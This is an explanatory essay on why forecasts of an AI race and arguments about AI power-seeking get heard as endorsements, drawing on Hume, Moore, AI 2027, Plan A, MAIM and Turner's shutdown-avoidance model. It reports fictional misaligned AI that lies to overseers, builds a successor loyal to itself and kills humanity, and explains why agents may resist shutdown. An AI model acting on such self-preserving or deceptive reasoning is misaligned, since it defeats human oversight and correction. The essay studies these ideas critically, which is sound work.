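# When warnings about AI are heard as approval of what they predict

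## What does it mean to hear a prediction as an endorsement?

"States will race to build superintelligence" is a prediction about governments. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and many people who predict a race to build it do so because they fear one. The prediction is a descriptive claim (a statement of what is, was or will be the case) and includes no normative claim (a statement of what is good or right, or of what someone ought to do). Some readers of such predictions still conclude that the author wants a race, that racing is acceptable, or that their own country should start racing. Biologists who explained aggression and scholars who explained war met much the same reaction decades before anyone forecast an AI race.

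Suppose three people read a prediction that states will race to build AI. A journalist concludes that the author favours the race. This is attributed approval, in which the reader decides that the author favours what the text describes. A student who used to think an AI race reckless begins to find it more acceptable, since it is evidently how states behave. This is moral acceptance, and the student may never have wondered what the author thinks. An official thinks the race is a disaster, knows the author agrees, and funds a national AI project anyway because other states will. This is a practical conclusion, a decision about what to do in light of the description. Any of these can happen without the other two. The journalist, for instance, may be appalled by the race that the author supposedly wants.

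Attributed approval, moral acceptance and practical conclusions each require different evidence. Attributed approval is a reader's belief that the author approves of what they predict. Researchers can ask readers whether they believe this, but to check whether the belief is correct they have to look at what else the author has written and done. Moral acceptance is a change in judgement, so researchers can detect it only by comparing people who have read the description with similar people who have not. The difficulty with practical conclusions is mostly causal, since a ministry that funds AI after reading a forecast might well have funded it anyway.

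The remedies differ too. An author who adds "I think this would be a disaster" may correct the journalist's misunderstanding, but the official already believed that. Evidence that rivals would keep to an agreement, or that a race would leave the country worse off even if it won, might change the official's mind. The student needs an argument about whether conduct is acceptable because it is common. Authors and critics can easily end up arguing about different things. A critic complains that a forecast will encourage a race, and the author replies, truthfully, that the forecast doesn't praise one.

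### Three kinds of AI warning

Three arguments about AI are especially easy to hear as endorsements of what they predict. Traces of all three appear in the warnings of Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who published a 20,000-word essay on the dangers of AI in January 2026.

The competitive-pressure argument is that rivalry will push firms or states into AI development that none of them would choose alone. Quartz summarised Amodei's version as the claim that the prize is too glittering for anyone to trust those in the race to slow it down, however large the risks. Others have written the argument as a story with dated events, such as *AI 2027*.

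According to the power-seeking argument, capable AI systems will tend to acquire resources and resist shutdown, because doing so helps with almost any goal. For example, a system meant to run a factory cannot run it once someone switches the system off. Fortune (2026) lists powerful AI escaping human control among the dangers Amodei has warned of for years, and the power-seeking argument is one explanation of why an AI system might try to escape.

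The inevitability argument is that somebody will build some form of advanced AI regardless of what any one actor chooses. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes humanity as entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". Readers could take "inevitable" as a lament, since the essay is about dangers, or as an excuse, since Amodei heads a company that builds the technology.

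### Hume on "is" and "ought"

The classic objection to getting an "ought" out of a description comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In the *Treatise of Human Nature*, Book III, Part I, he argues that reason alone cannot tell right from wrong. Morals move people to act and reason by itself does not, so the rules of morality cannot be conclusions of reason. He also argues that vice is not a fact an observer could discover in the deed. Someone who examines a wilful murder will find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but will find the vice only by looking inward and noticing their own disapproval.

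Hume then adds a remark that has become more famous than the argument. The writers on morality he has read begin by establishing that God exists or by making observations about human affairs. At first they connect their terms with "is" and "is not", but then every sentence has an "ought" in it. Hume writes, "This change is imperceptible; but is, however, of the last consequence." He argues that because "ought" expresses a new relation, a writer should give a reason why it follows from statements of an entirely different kind.

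Hume asked writers to explain how they moved from "is" to "ought". Later philosophers turned his request into a rule of logic. As John Searle stated it, in a passage quoted in *Is Hume's Law a valid argument against empirical bioethics?*, no set of descriptive statements can entail an evaluative one without at least one evaluative premise. Curry (2006), in *Who's Afraid of the Naturalistic Fallacy?*, gives the example that if you want to get to Grand Central Station, and the Number 4 train goes there, then you ought to take it. Without the premise that you want to get there, the conclusion doesn't follow. Philosophers still dispute how far the rule reaches, and Quintelier and Zijlstra (2014), in *How (not) to argue about is/ought inferences in the cognitive sciences*, point out that it governs deductive inference, not the looser kind that people hold open to revision.

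By this rule, the prediction that states will race to develop AI implies neither that they should nor that they should not. An author who offers it as a warning also assumes, roughly, that a race would end badly and that somebody should prevent it, but may well leave this out because it seems too obvious to state. A reader who does not share or guess that assumption sees only a description and can add any judgment to it.

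Hume's remark does not apply to attributed approval, however. From the fact that someone wrote that states will race, the journalist infers a supposed fact about what that person wants. The inference may be a poor guess, but it contains no "ought", so a critic who accuses the journalist of confusing "is" with "ought" has misdescribed the mistake.

### The naturalistic fallacy, in two senses

People usually call inferring an "ought" from an "is" the naturalistic fallacy. The philosopher G. E. Moore, who coined the phrase in *Principia Ethica* (1903), used it for the mistake of identifying good with some other property, such as being pleasant. He held that "good", like "yellow", stands for something simple, which nobody can define by breaking it into parts.

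Moore's main argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) sets it out, is the open-question argument. Suppose that being good were the same as being pleasant. Then "pleasure is good" would mean the same as "pleasure is pleasure", and once we knew that something was pleasant, there would be no further question of whether it was good. But that question still makes sense, and the same is true if we replace "pleasant" with "highly evolved" or anything else. He found the naturalistic fallacy in the hedonist Jeremy Bentham and the evolutionary thinker Herbert Spencer, but also in T. H. Green, who based ethics on metaphysics, so the word "naturalistic" did not fit every view Moore applied it to.

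The encyclopedia reports no consensus on whether the argument succeeds. One objection is that it begs the question, because Moore's opponent holds that "pleasure is good" is true by definition. Another is that goodness might be identical with some natural property even though the concepts differ. "Water" and "H2O" are different concepts, yet they pick out the same property, and it took experiments to discover this. Moore's defenders answer that no such discovery is possible about goodness.

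Outside philosophy, hardly anyone uses "naturalistic fallacy" in Moore's sense. When the biologist E. O. Wilson used the term in *For Sociobiology* (1975) to defend his work on the evolution of social behaviour, he meant the error that "uncritically concludes that what is, should be". Lorraine Daston's *The Naturalistic Fallacy Is Modern* traces how the meaning drifted. By the 1930s philosophers were regularly confusing Moore's fallacy with Hume's remark, although Hume had committed the fallacy by Moore's standard, because he derived moral judgements from the passions. William Frankena tried to separate the two in 1939, without much effect, and nearly fifty years later Bernard Williams was still calling the phrase a "spectacular misnomer". Curry counts at least eight different mistakes that go by the name, including assuming that what exists ought to exist and substituting an explanation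 for a justification.

In debates over sociobiology and similar subjects, "the naturalistic fallacy" nearly always means inferring that what is natural is good or right. Moore also condemned that inference, calling it "certainly fallacious" in *Naturalistic Ethics*, the second chapter of his book. But his technical charge is about how people define "good", and someone can make this inference without any view on that. For example, someone might argue that rivalry between states is natural and that states should therefore be free to race. That argument leaves out a premise, and the useful response is to ask for it.

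### Bridge premises

The missing piece is a bridge premise: the normative premise, often unstated, that an argument needs to get from a description to an "ought". With it in place, the argument looks like this:

- Descriptive premise: States will race to build superintelligence.
- Bridge premise: States ought to do whatever states will in fact do.
- Normative conclusion: States ought to race to build superintelligence.

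The argument is now valid, but clearly nobody should accept it, because the bridge premise would justify every war that anyone correctly predicted. Writing down an unstated premise often exposes a flaw in this way. Curry describes how the philosopher Peter Singer did this with an argument of Wilson's. Wilson argued that because our genes come from a common pool and will return to it, we ought not to imperil the human gene pool. That conclusion requires the premise that we ought not to endanger the long-term survival of our genes, which Wilson had neither stated nor defended.

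*Moral reasoning skills*, a 2025 paper on the education of health professionals, recommends asking a speaker for any premise missing from their argument or, failing that, supplying the one that makes the argument strongest. This is sound advice when the speaker is arguing for the conclusion, but it can backfire with a warning. A reader who mistakes a warning about an AI race for an argument in favor of racing will supply the premise that argument needs and then attribute it to the author.

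More tempting bridge premises than the one above are in circulation, and they belong to different kinds of dispute.

**"What is natural is good."** On this premise, if states naturally compete for power, a race between them is good, or at least unobjectionable. Whether the premise is true is an ethical question that more research on states wouldn't settle. Hume considered the meanings of "natural" and found none that supported it. If "natural" means not miraculous, vice is as natural as virtue. If it means usual, heroic virtue is as unnatural as extreme brutality. If it means not artificial, no action is natural, since people perform all actions by design. Daston adds that natural history has examples for every position, such as monogamous albatrosses and polygamous red-winged blackbirds. Even Curry, who believes that moral values grow out of evolved human desires, does not accept the premise.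 All values could be natural phenomena without all natural phenomena being good.

**"One should do what survival requires."** This one is harder to dismiss, because most people accept something like it. It also needs more help from the facts than a quick statement of the argument suggests:

- Other states will race to build superintelligence.
- A state that holds back while others race will not survive.
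- A state should do what its survival requires.
- Therefore each state should race.

The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that a state which holds back will not survive. This is a question of strategy and fact, including whether the leader in such a race could destroy the others and whether rivals could check on one another well enough to stop together. The form of reasoning is respectable. Moore himself allowed, in *Naturalistic Ethics*, that a theory of how things develop may help to show what it is possible to attain and by what means. The remaining ethical question is whose survival counts. If a race endangers humanity as a whole, the same bridge premise, applied to humanity instead of a single state, implies that states should not race. An official can work through all of this without coming to think any better of racing, so a practical conclusion does not depend on moral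 acceptance.

The claim "What cannot be stopped should not be resisted" combines a dispute about forecasting with one about responsibility. The forecasting dispute is about whether anyone can stop the thing in question. The answer depends largely on who "anyone" is, since all companies and states acting together could perhaps prevent what no single one could. The dispute about responsibility is over what to do if resistance really would be futile. Some people will think resisting is a waste of effort, while others will think one should refuse to take part regardless. But even if resisting is a waste of effort, that is no reason to help bring the outcome about or to call it good.

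The premise has a long political history. According to Daston, by the mid-nineteenth century conservatives were appealing to nature to argue that things are as they must be and that attempts at improvement are futile or worse. Thomas Malthus had helped establish this kind of argument by citing "the inevitable laws of our nature" in his answer to the reformer William Godwin. Moore replied to the evolutionists of his own day partly on factual grounds. He argued that the process they revered as a law of nature had occurred under particular conditions, and that under other conditions the same laws would bring about the extinction of man.

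### The opposite error

People can also make the opposite mistake and judge a prediction false because it is unwelcome, as in "an AI race would be a catastrophe, so states will not race." This is the moralistic fallacy, a term that now covers any argument from "this would be bad" to "this is not so". The Harvard bacteriologist Bernard Davis proposed the term for something narrower. Davis wrote *The moralistic fallacy* (1978) in response to a *Nature* editorial on the idea of a code to protect society from dangerous knowledge. Davis argued that blocking an area of inquiry on moral grounds fixes our knowledge of that area where it stands, and so in effect attempts to derive an "is" from an "ought". James Crow, reviewing a collection of Davis's essays, likewise described the fallacy as the converse of the naturalistic fallacy.

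In defending research on human behavioural genetics, Davis urged people to base the goal of racial justice on moral conviction rather than on factual assumptions that later findings might overturn. Similarly, people who are calm about an AI race only because they are sure it won't happen will have no case ready against it if it does.

It can be reasonable to argue that an outcome is unlikely because it would be bad. If governments understand that a race would be catastrophic, they have a motive to avoid it, which is some evidence that they will. But this argument assumes that governments will act to avoid a danger they all recognize, and people who make the competitive-pressure argument deny that. It is also reasonable to object that publishing a forecast may do harm, but that objection has no bearing on whether the forecast is true.

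## How have forecasts of an AI race been read as calls to race?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), probably the most widely read forecast of an AI race, is a story told in dated instalments. It runs from 2025 to 2030, as an American and a Chinese AI company try to outrun each other. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, once worked on governance at OpenAI and now directs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit. According to the nonprofit's *About Us* page, four of the five authors wrote the content and the fifth, the blogger Scott Alexander, rewrote it "in an engaging style".

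### What *AI 2027* depicts

The American company, OpenBrain, is fictional. It uses its AI systems to speed up AI research, so each system helps build the next. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, has less computing power and stays some months behind, even after China pools the work of its AI companies and steals one of OpenBrain's models. By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human. The company's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and they ask to shelve it until they know more. But their evidence is circumstantial, DeepCent is only two months behind, and a pause might give China the lead.

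A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo. The government then sets up a committee with the company to oversee it. In October the committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits in two.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than the company. China's leader, now also frightened of misaligned AI, offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause, and OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why America should stop when it is winning. The AI systems on each side persuade their governments to build up arms and then to agree to a sham peace. In 2030 the AI that now runs both economies kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

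In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. Researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them in contradictory lies, shut the system down and build a less capable one whose reasoning people can read. OpenBrain loses its lead as a result. To protect the company's position, the President shuts down the projects of the five trailing American companies and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's total rises from 20% to 50%. Early in 2028 the President could make a deal with China but chooses a strategy called "We win, they lose", so the contest with China continues in this ending too.

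AI 2027 presents the competitive-pressure argument as a story. Nobody on its oversight committee wants an AI that works against them, and half of the members might have voted differently if the rival company DeepCent had been two years behind.

Kokotajlo and colleagues saw that readers might take their scenario for advice. On its website, they write that it "is not a recommendation or exhortation" and that their goal is predictive accuracy. In a note attached to this statement, in *Footnotes*, Kokotajlo and Lifland write that people sometimes mix prediction and recommendation because they hope for a self-fulfilling prophecy, a prediction that helps to make itself true because people act on it. "We emphatically are not doing this," they add; "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass!" The PDF edition has a different foreword, without the disclaimer or the note. Its readers find a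 similar denial only if they follow a pointer at the October 2027 vote to an appendix.

### Vance, the pause and China

In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo on his podcast, under the title *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Vice President JD Vance, a later guest, mentioned that he had read the paper by "the guy that you had on". Douthat asked whether the American government would be capable of a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance answered that he didn't know, partly because of the arms race. If America paused and China did not, he said, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

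A critic who writes as SE Gyges cites this exchange in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a debate on the forum LessWrong. Whether or not *AI 2027* was meant as a recommendation, Gyges writes, it "is broadly received as one". Gyges adds that people read it as a warning about competition with China, when it was supposed to warn about unsafe AI. If the aim was to get the White House to take a pause seriously, Gyges writes, it "appears to have failed completely".

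Gyges is describing attributed approval, but Vance's answer isn't an example of it. Vance did not suggest that Kokotajlo wanted a race, or that a race would be good. He was beginning to draw a practical conclusion about what the United States should do if China would not stop, and he left it open. Vance is also the example Gyges offers for the word "broadly", and one politician is little evidence for that.

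Another participant in the debate thought Gyges had read Vance uncharitably. This person argued that American policymakers had been competing with China for more than a decade and habitually responded to any new technology by saying that America must beat China to it. Given that history, the participant thought it remarkable that a single piece of writing had led a Vice President not to dismiss a pause out of hand. Gyges still disagreed, arguing that if policymakers have to choose between pausing and keeping up with China, "the pause loses 100 times out of 100".

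The two disagree about what Vance would have said if he hadn't read *AI 2027*, and the transcript doesn't show who is right. Douthat's question already referred to the arms race as something Vance had been describing, so Vance may well have been worried about China before he read the scenario. The interview is therefore weak evidence that the scenario made him keener to race, and about equally weak evidence that it made him more open to a pause.

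*AI 2027* does not support Vance's worry about pausing when China does not. His reasoning is a short version of the survival argument, that a state must not hold back because it will not survive if it does. In the race ending, people who reason this way about DeepCent being two months behind win the vote, and then their own AI kills them. In the slowdown ending, China does not pause, which is the case Vance asked about. America gives up its lead but keeps five times as much computing power as its rival and slowly pulls ahead again, while DeepCent settles for a safety method that doesn't work. The scenario could be wrong about every step of this, but a reader who concludes from it that America must race accepts its premise about China and ignores its premise about Agent-4.

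Gyges blames the way *AI 2027* tells its story. The arms race with a Chinese company drives the plot, and the thriller material about it overshadows the material on safety. Eli Lifland and his co-authors chose the scenario form for its vividness. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he explains that a scenario is a good way to reach a wide audience because the matter feels "more pressing or real" than it does in an abstract argument. But spies, stolen models and a rival two months behind are more familiar and easier to picture than an AI with subtly wrong goals, so the vivid writing may well have made the rival, rather than the AI, feel like the pressing danger.

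Gyges also has a sharper objection to the plot. The Chinese AI turns out misaligned in both endings, and only the American one ever turns out safe, so nobody in the story has to choose between safety and America's position. A defender of the scenario, posting as S.K., replied that the first superintelligence has to be aligned whoever builds it. If China took care and America did not, the American AI would still destroy the world or sell it to Beijing. This is a fair account of the scenario's reasoning, and the race ending supports it, since America wins and its citizens die with everybody else. But the example is S.K.'s own. *AI 2027* never shows a careful China and a reckless America, the version that would have made it hardest to mistake the moral for "beat China". S.K. half conceded the point, wondering whether someone should write the story with the roles reversed.

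### The two endings as a policy pitch

Some readers instead took *AI 2027* as advice to do what the government does in the slowdown ending. When the story reaches the vote, the website has readers choose between a red button, which leads to extinction, and a green one, which leads to a future in which humans stay in control. They argue that an explanatory note hardly matters with this layout, because anyone offered those two buttons will conclude that the White House should follow the green ending, which includes bringing in outside oversight and concentrating the country's computing power in one project. The story is also detailed enough for particular officials to imagine themselves taking these steps. The Vice President, for example, campaigns in March 2028 on having kept OpenBrain from creating dangerous superintelligence.

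Kokotajlo and colleagues anticipated this too. In an appendix titled "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation", they explain that they first wrote the race ending as the most plausible continuation. They then wrote a second ending by asking what would be most likely to leave humans in control if everything up to the vote had already gone as badly as they described. The second ending is therefore a rescue from a position nobody would choose to get into. They add that they "do not endorse many of the choices made in either branch", though they do endorse some. For example, they think slowing down was the better choice at the vote.

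People who heard a pitch were partly right, because the authors do approve of the green button. But they do not approve of everything that follows when a reader presses it, and they have described the results in terms people don't usually use for a policy they are selling. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that if someone does manage to align the AI, power goes by default to at most a few dozen technology executives and officials, an arrangement he thought one could fairly call "technofeudalism". The team later summed up *AI 2027* as a prediction of either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

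Readers could still easily mistake the second ending of *AI 2027* for a recommendation. *AI 2027* offers only two endings, introduces the second as "a more hopeful way things could end", and leaves its actual recommendations to later work. An appendix explains that the second ending is not a recommendation.

### *AI 2040: Plan A*

AI Futures Project published the later work, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. In the announcement, the team explains that they named the scenario Plan A "because it's a recommendation, not a prediction". They think it should happen and consider it "plausible enough to aim for".

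In the new story the United States and China agree to stop racing. Since neither trusts the other, the agreement has to work even if both try to cheat. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), in which Alexander explains the plan on his blog, goes through the steps:

- The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and only a few factories can make.
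- They track down the chips that already exist. The team estimates that they could find 98.5% of them.
- They move the chips into data centres that the other side's auditors may inspect.
- They then let AI improve at the same monitored pace in both countries, and halt in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts.

The halt gives researchers years to work on alignment with help from the expert-level systems. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, rather than in 2030 as it would have without the agreement.

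The scenario combines recommendation with forecast, so "Recommendation, not a prediction" is a little too simple. Alexander says the team wrote the story so that America makes only good choices, by fiat, while other countries have to behave believably, which includes trying to thwart America when that serves their interests. Washington's actions in the story are therefore recommendations, and Beijing's responses are forecasts. The scenario's website describes it more accurately as "a detailed forecast and recommendation". Mixing the two is reasonable because nobody can sensibly recommend a policy without predicting what it would lead to, and here the reader can tell them apart by who is acting.

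The press largely followed the label. Axios' *First look* introduced the plan as a "prescription" to slow everything down. Semafor's reporter wrote that the group was "advocating" cooperation between the United States and China on a temporary pause. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), presenting an interview with Kokotajlo for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, described the plan as a proposal and not a prediction. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the person who started the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* likewise told readers not to expect a straightforward prediction. All four correctly attribute approval of the plan to its authors.

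Critics instead attacked the plan's realism. Semafor's reporter thought it read "a bit like a fairy tale", in which world leaders suddenly put greed and politics aside. One reader commenting under the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the authors seemed to assume America's political leaders would have adopted the AI safety community's way of thinking by 2028, and asked why the government did not simply take over the AI companies, since that would be popular. If these objections treat the plan as a forecast of American politics, they mistake a recommendation for a prediction, the reverse of the confusion over *AI 2027*, because the authors stipulated that America would choose well. But the objections are relevant if they dispute the claim that the plan is plausible enough to aim for. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of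 happening. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does.

Kokotajlo's team spent a year explaining that its forecast wasn't advocacy, and it seems reluctant to say that it is now advocating a course of action. Kokotajlo told Axios that the right course is worth recommending even to people who will probably ignore the advice. But when Semafor's reporter asked whether a more optimistic message might sell better, he answered that the goal was careful analysis, not persuasion, and that he hoped more savvy people would turn it into something compelling.

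It is unclear whether anyone in power will act on Plan A. By mid-September 2026, two months after it appeared, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had made new commitments in connection with a proposed AI slowdown, which experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Plan A may have influenced these commitments, but the timing alone doesn't establish that, because many other events that year had also made people nervous about AI.

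### *Superintelligence Strategy*

With *AI 2027* and Plan A, a reader who looks can find out what the authors favour. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang published in March 2025, is harder to sort. Its central idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a name modelled on the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. The reasoning goes like this:

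1. A state sees that a rival is getting close to superintelligence.
2. If the rival loses control of it, everyone is in danger. If the rival keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. Either way the first state's survival is at risk.
3. The first state therefore has a strong motive to stop the project before it succeeds.
4. It also has the means. It can spy on the project, sabotage it from inside, attack it through computer networks or, in the last resort, bomb the data centres, which are large and hard to hide.
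5. The rival can work all this out. It expects that a bid for dominance would provoke sabotage, and so it holds back.
6. The same is true with the roles reversed, so each side deters the other.

MAIM only partly resembles nuclear deterrence, which rests on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeds, so a state has to judge how close the project is to success and may have to act on a guess.

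"Superintelligence Strategy" both describes and recommends mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage rival projects. Its abstract says that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in". But the paper also presents MAIM as the deterrence part of a strategy it recommends to governments, and it advises them on how to keep MAIM stable, for instance by building data centres away from cities and making clear in advance which projects would provoke an attack. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two AI policy researchers, complained that the paper blurs descriptive and normative claims.

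The complaint matters because the two kinds of claim need different support. If MAIM is a description, it needs evidence that states can see into each other's AI projects, that sabotage would set a project back for long, and that governments would risk a war over a data centre. If MAIM is a recommendation, it could be a good idea even if no state behaves that way yet, and the question is whether the world would be safer if states did. An author who switches between the two can answer the objection that states are not prepared to act this way by saying that they should be, and the objection that it would be dangerous by saying that it is happening anyway.

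A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article conceded that the paper "could have been clearer". In September 2025 Hendrycks and a co-author, Adam Khoja, distinguished what they expect by default from what they propose. They expect that, if nobody plans ahead, states that feel threatened by a rival's project will attack it, without agreed limits and with poor information. They called this default unstructured preemption. Their proposals are meant to make such attacks less likely and less prone to escalate.

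This is an improvement because it separates the prediction that states will be tempted to sabotage one another from the recommendation that they agree on limits first. The only premise needed to connect the two is a modest one, that an unplanned conflict is worse than an orderly stand-off. Doctors who hand out clean needles similarly expect people to inject drugs without recommending it. The same distinction can be applied to the political scientist John Mearsheimer's theory of great-power rivalry, which he offers as both an explanation and a guide to conduct.

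The distinction doesn't remove all the approval, though. Deterrence works only if the threat is believable, so anyone who recommends a stable form of MAIM is also recommending that states keep the ability to sabotage each other's AI projects. Readers are right to attribute that much to Hendrycks and his co-authors, but wrong to think they are calling for a race to superintelligence, because they expect rivals to sabotage any state that tries to get there first. Moral acceptance is a more plausible side effect here than with *AI 2027*. Bombing another country's data centre in peacetime sounds like an act of war, but it may sound less like one to somebody who has just learned that such sabotage is the default.

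The AI Futures Project has presented the idea both as a prediction and as a proposal. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, China wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it cannot get one, and Kokotajlo and colleagues refer readers to *Superintelligence Strategy* for the nuclear parallel. They predict this threat in a story they hope will not come true. In Plan A, the AI Futures Project has humanity deliberately enter "a regime of mutually assured compute destruction". Kokotajlo said in the 80,000 Hours interview that he wants the data centres built under an agreement to be destroyed if it collapses. Part of his reasoning is that the world will by then have many more AI chips than when the agreement began, so a new race would go even faster than the one it prevented. The destruction is much the same in both scenarios, but readers can tell that the AI Futures Project favours it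 only in Plan A because the project stated which scenario was its plan.

### *Situational Awareness*

Some forecasts of a race really are calls to win it. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays. He thought it strikingly plausible that by 2027 AI systems could do the work of an AI researcher, with superintelligence following soon after. He predicted that the American government would then be drawn into building superintelligence, much as it had been drawn into building the atomic bomb.

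Aschenbrenner explicitly argued that the United States and its allies had to stay ahead, and he titled one of his chapters "The Free World Must Prevail". He thought superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, and that a dictatorship which got there first might never lose power. He wanted American companies to guard their research far more closely against Chinese spies, and he wanted the huge data centres built in America or in allied democracies. He also wanted a lead partly because he worried about losing control of the AI, and a country can spend some months on safety only if it is well ahead of its rival.

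In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that America should win the AI race and build faster to do so. Readers who come away with that view have understood him. They would misread him only if they thought he favoured a reckless race, since he wanted the lead partly to avoid one. He bases his conclusion on the premise that a democratic lead is the best protection against both tyranny and accidents. He states this premise explicitly, so critics can attack it without first having to show that he holds it.

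Former OpenAI employees led both *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*. Both treat 2027 as a likely turning point, and in both China steals or threatens to steal American AI. When *AI 2027* came out, *Even God Can't Skip the Bureaucrats* (2025), a review in The Algorithmic Bridge, grouped it with *Situational Awareness* and an optimistic essay by Amodei as work of "similar quality, similar depth, similar angle". The main difference the reviewer saw was that *AI 2027* was far more concrete. The comparison did not mention that Aschenbrenner wanted America to win the race he predicted in *Situational Awareness*, while the *AI 2027* team hoped theirs would never happen. Readers who first met the forecast of a race in Aschenbrenner's version, with its call to win, could easily have read the same call into *AI 2027* a year later.

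## Why do arguments that AI will seek power sound like approval of power-seeking?

Agent-4, the misaligned AI in *AI 2027*, could work against its makers without valuing power for its own sake. According to the power-seeking argument, gaining resources and avoiding shutdown are good ways to achieve most goals. But people also use words like "good", "rational" and "optimal" to express approval, and the argument is hard to state without such words.

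### From "drives" to instrumental reasons

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the argument its modern form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), where he warned that AI systems with harmless goals may still do harm. He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, prevent changes to their goals, protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and he wanted designers to take them into account.

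The philosopher Nick Bostrom then separated two claims. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the first the orthogonality thesis: more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant system might care only about counting grains of sand. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. For survival, the reasoning goes like this:

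1. An agent has a goal that reaches into the future.
2. If the agent is still running later, it can do things that make success more likely.
3. It therefore has an instrumental reason to keep running, even if it places no value on its own existence.

The word "reason" here means what it does in Curry's example of the Number 4 train, which leaves open whether the trip is a good idea. A critic of Omohundro missed this distinction in Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University. The critic summarised the danger by saying that, for such systems, the goals "will always justify the means". Omohundro claimed that certain means serve a goal, not that the goal justifies them. The critic probably meant "justify" from the system's point of view, but a reader could easily take it as a defence of the system.

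Bostrom expected this kind of confusion. He wrote about "intelligence" rather than "rationality" because some philosophers use "rationality" in a "normatively thicker" sense. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about any pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. Bostrom allowed that the man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. Bostrom also separated what a system would do from whether its behaviour would be morally justifiable. He objected to Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and people have no such urge to file a tax return, even though filing one helps with most of their goals.

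### A small example of shutdown

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states part of the argument mathematically, using a standard model from reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by numerical rewards. A reward function gives every state of the world a number. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and it is optimal for a reward function if no other policy collects more reward.

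Suppose a system chooses once between shutting down and staying on. Shutting down leads to a single outcome, Off. Staying on lets the system pick one of three outcomes, A, B or C, and remain there. Each of the four outcomes gets a random reward, drawn independently from the same range, with no ties. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the optimal policy is to stay on for three quarters of reward functions.

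Turner and colleagues' method is to swap rewards between outcomes, which shows where the three quarters come from:

| Rewards | Off | A | B | C | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Shut down |
| Swap Off with A | 5 | 9 | 3 | 1 | Stay on, choose A |
| Swap Off with B | 3 | 5 | 9 | 1 | Stay on, choose B |
| Swap Off with C | 1 | 5 | 3 | 9 | Stay on, choose C |

For every set of rewards that makes shutdown best, three corresponding sets make staying on best. If a system that stays on can reach *n* outcomes, staying on is best for *n*/(*n* + 1) of the reward sets, so 99 outcomes would give 99%. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) derives a fraction of this form for trained systems. This fraction is the share of goals consistent with a system's training that would lead the system to avoid shutdown in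 a new situation.

"Optimal" in the last column means only "scores highest with these numbers". Shutting down is optimal in the first row and staying on in the second, although the outcomes themselves haven't changed. If C were a massacre, giving it a 9 would still make it optimal.

"Power" has a similarly thin meaning. Turner and colleagues define it as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it, roughly, as the average reward a system could secure from a given state across many reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a system stuck with one outcome has a power of 1/2, and a system that can choose the better of two outcomes has a power of 2/3. A student who picks a broad degree to keep more careers open is seeking power in this sense.

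### Where the argument stands

The three quarters in the example are a share of reward functions, not of the AI systems anyone will build. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify good rewards, though they thought it might be hard to find ones that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. They also acknowledged that real systems are rarely optimal, and they only conjectured that optimal systems would tend to gather resources at others' expense. Turner and Tadepalli's later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, went beyond optimal policies to other models of decision-making, including ones that learn.

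In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that arguments that AI will seek power do not establish that catastrophe will follow. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The warning depends on the third claim. Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

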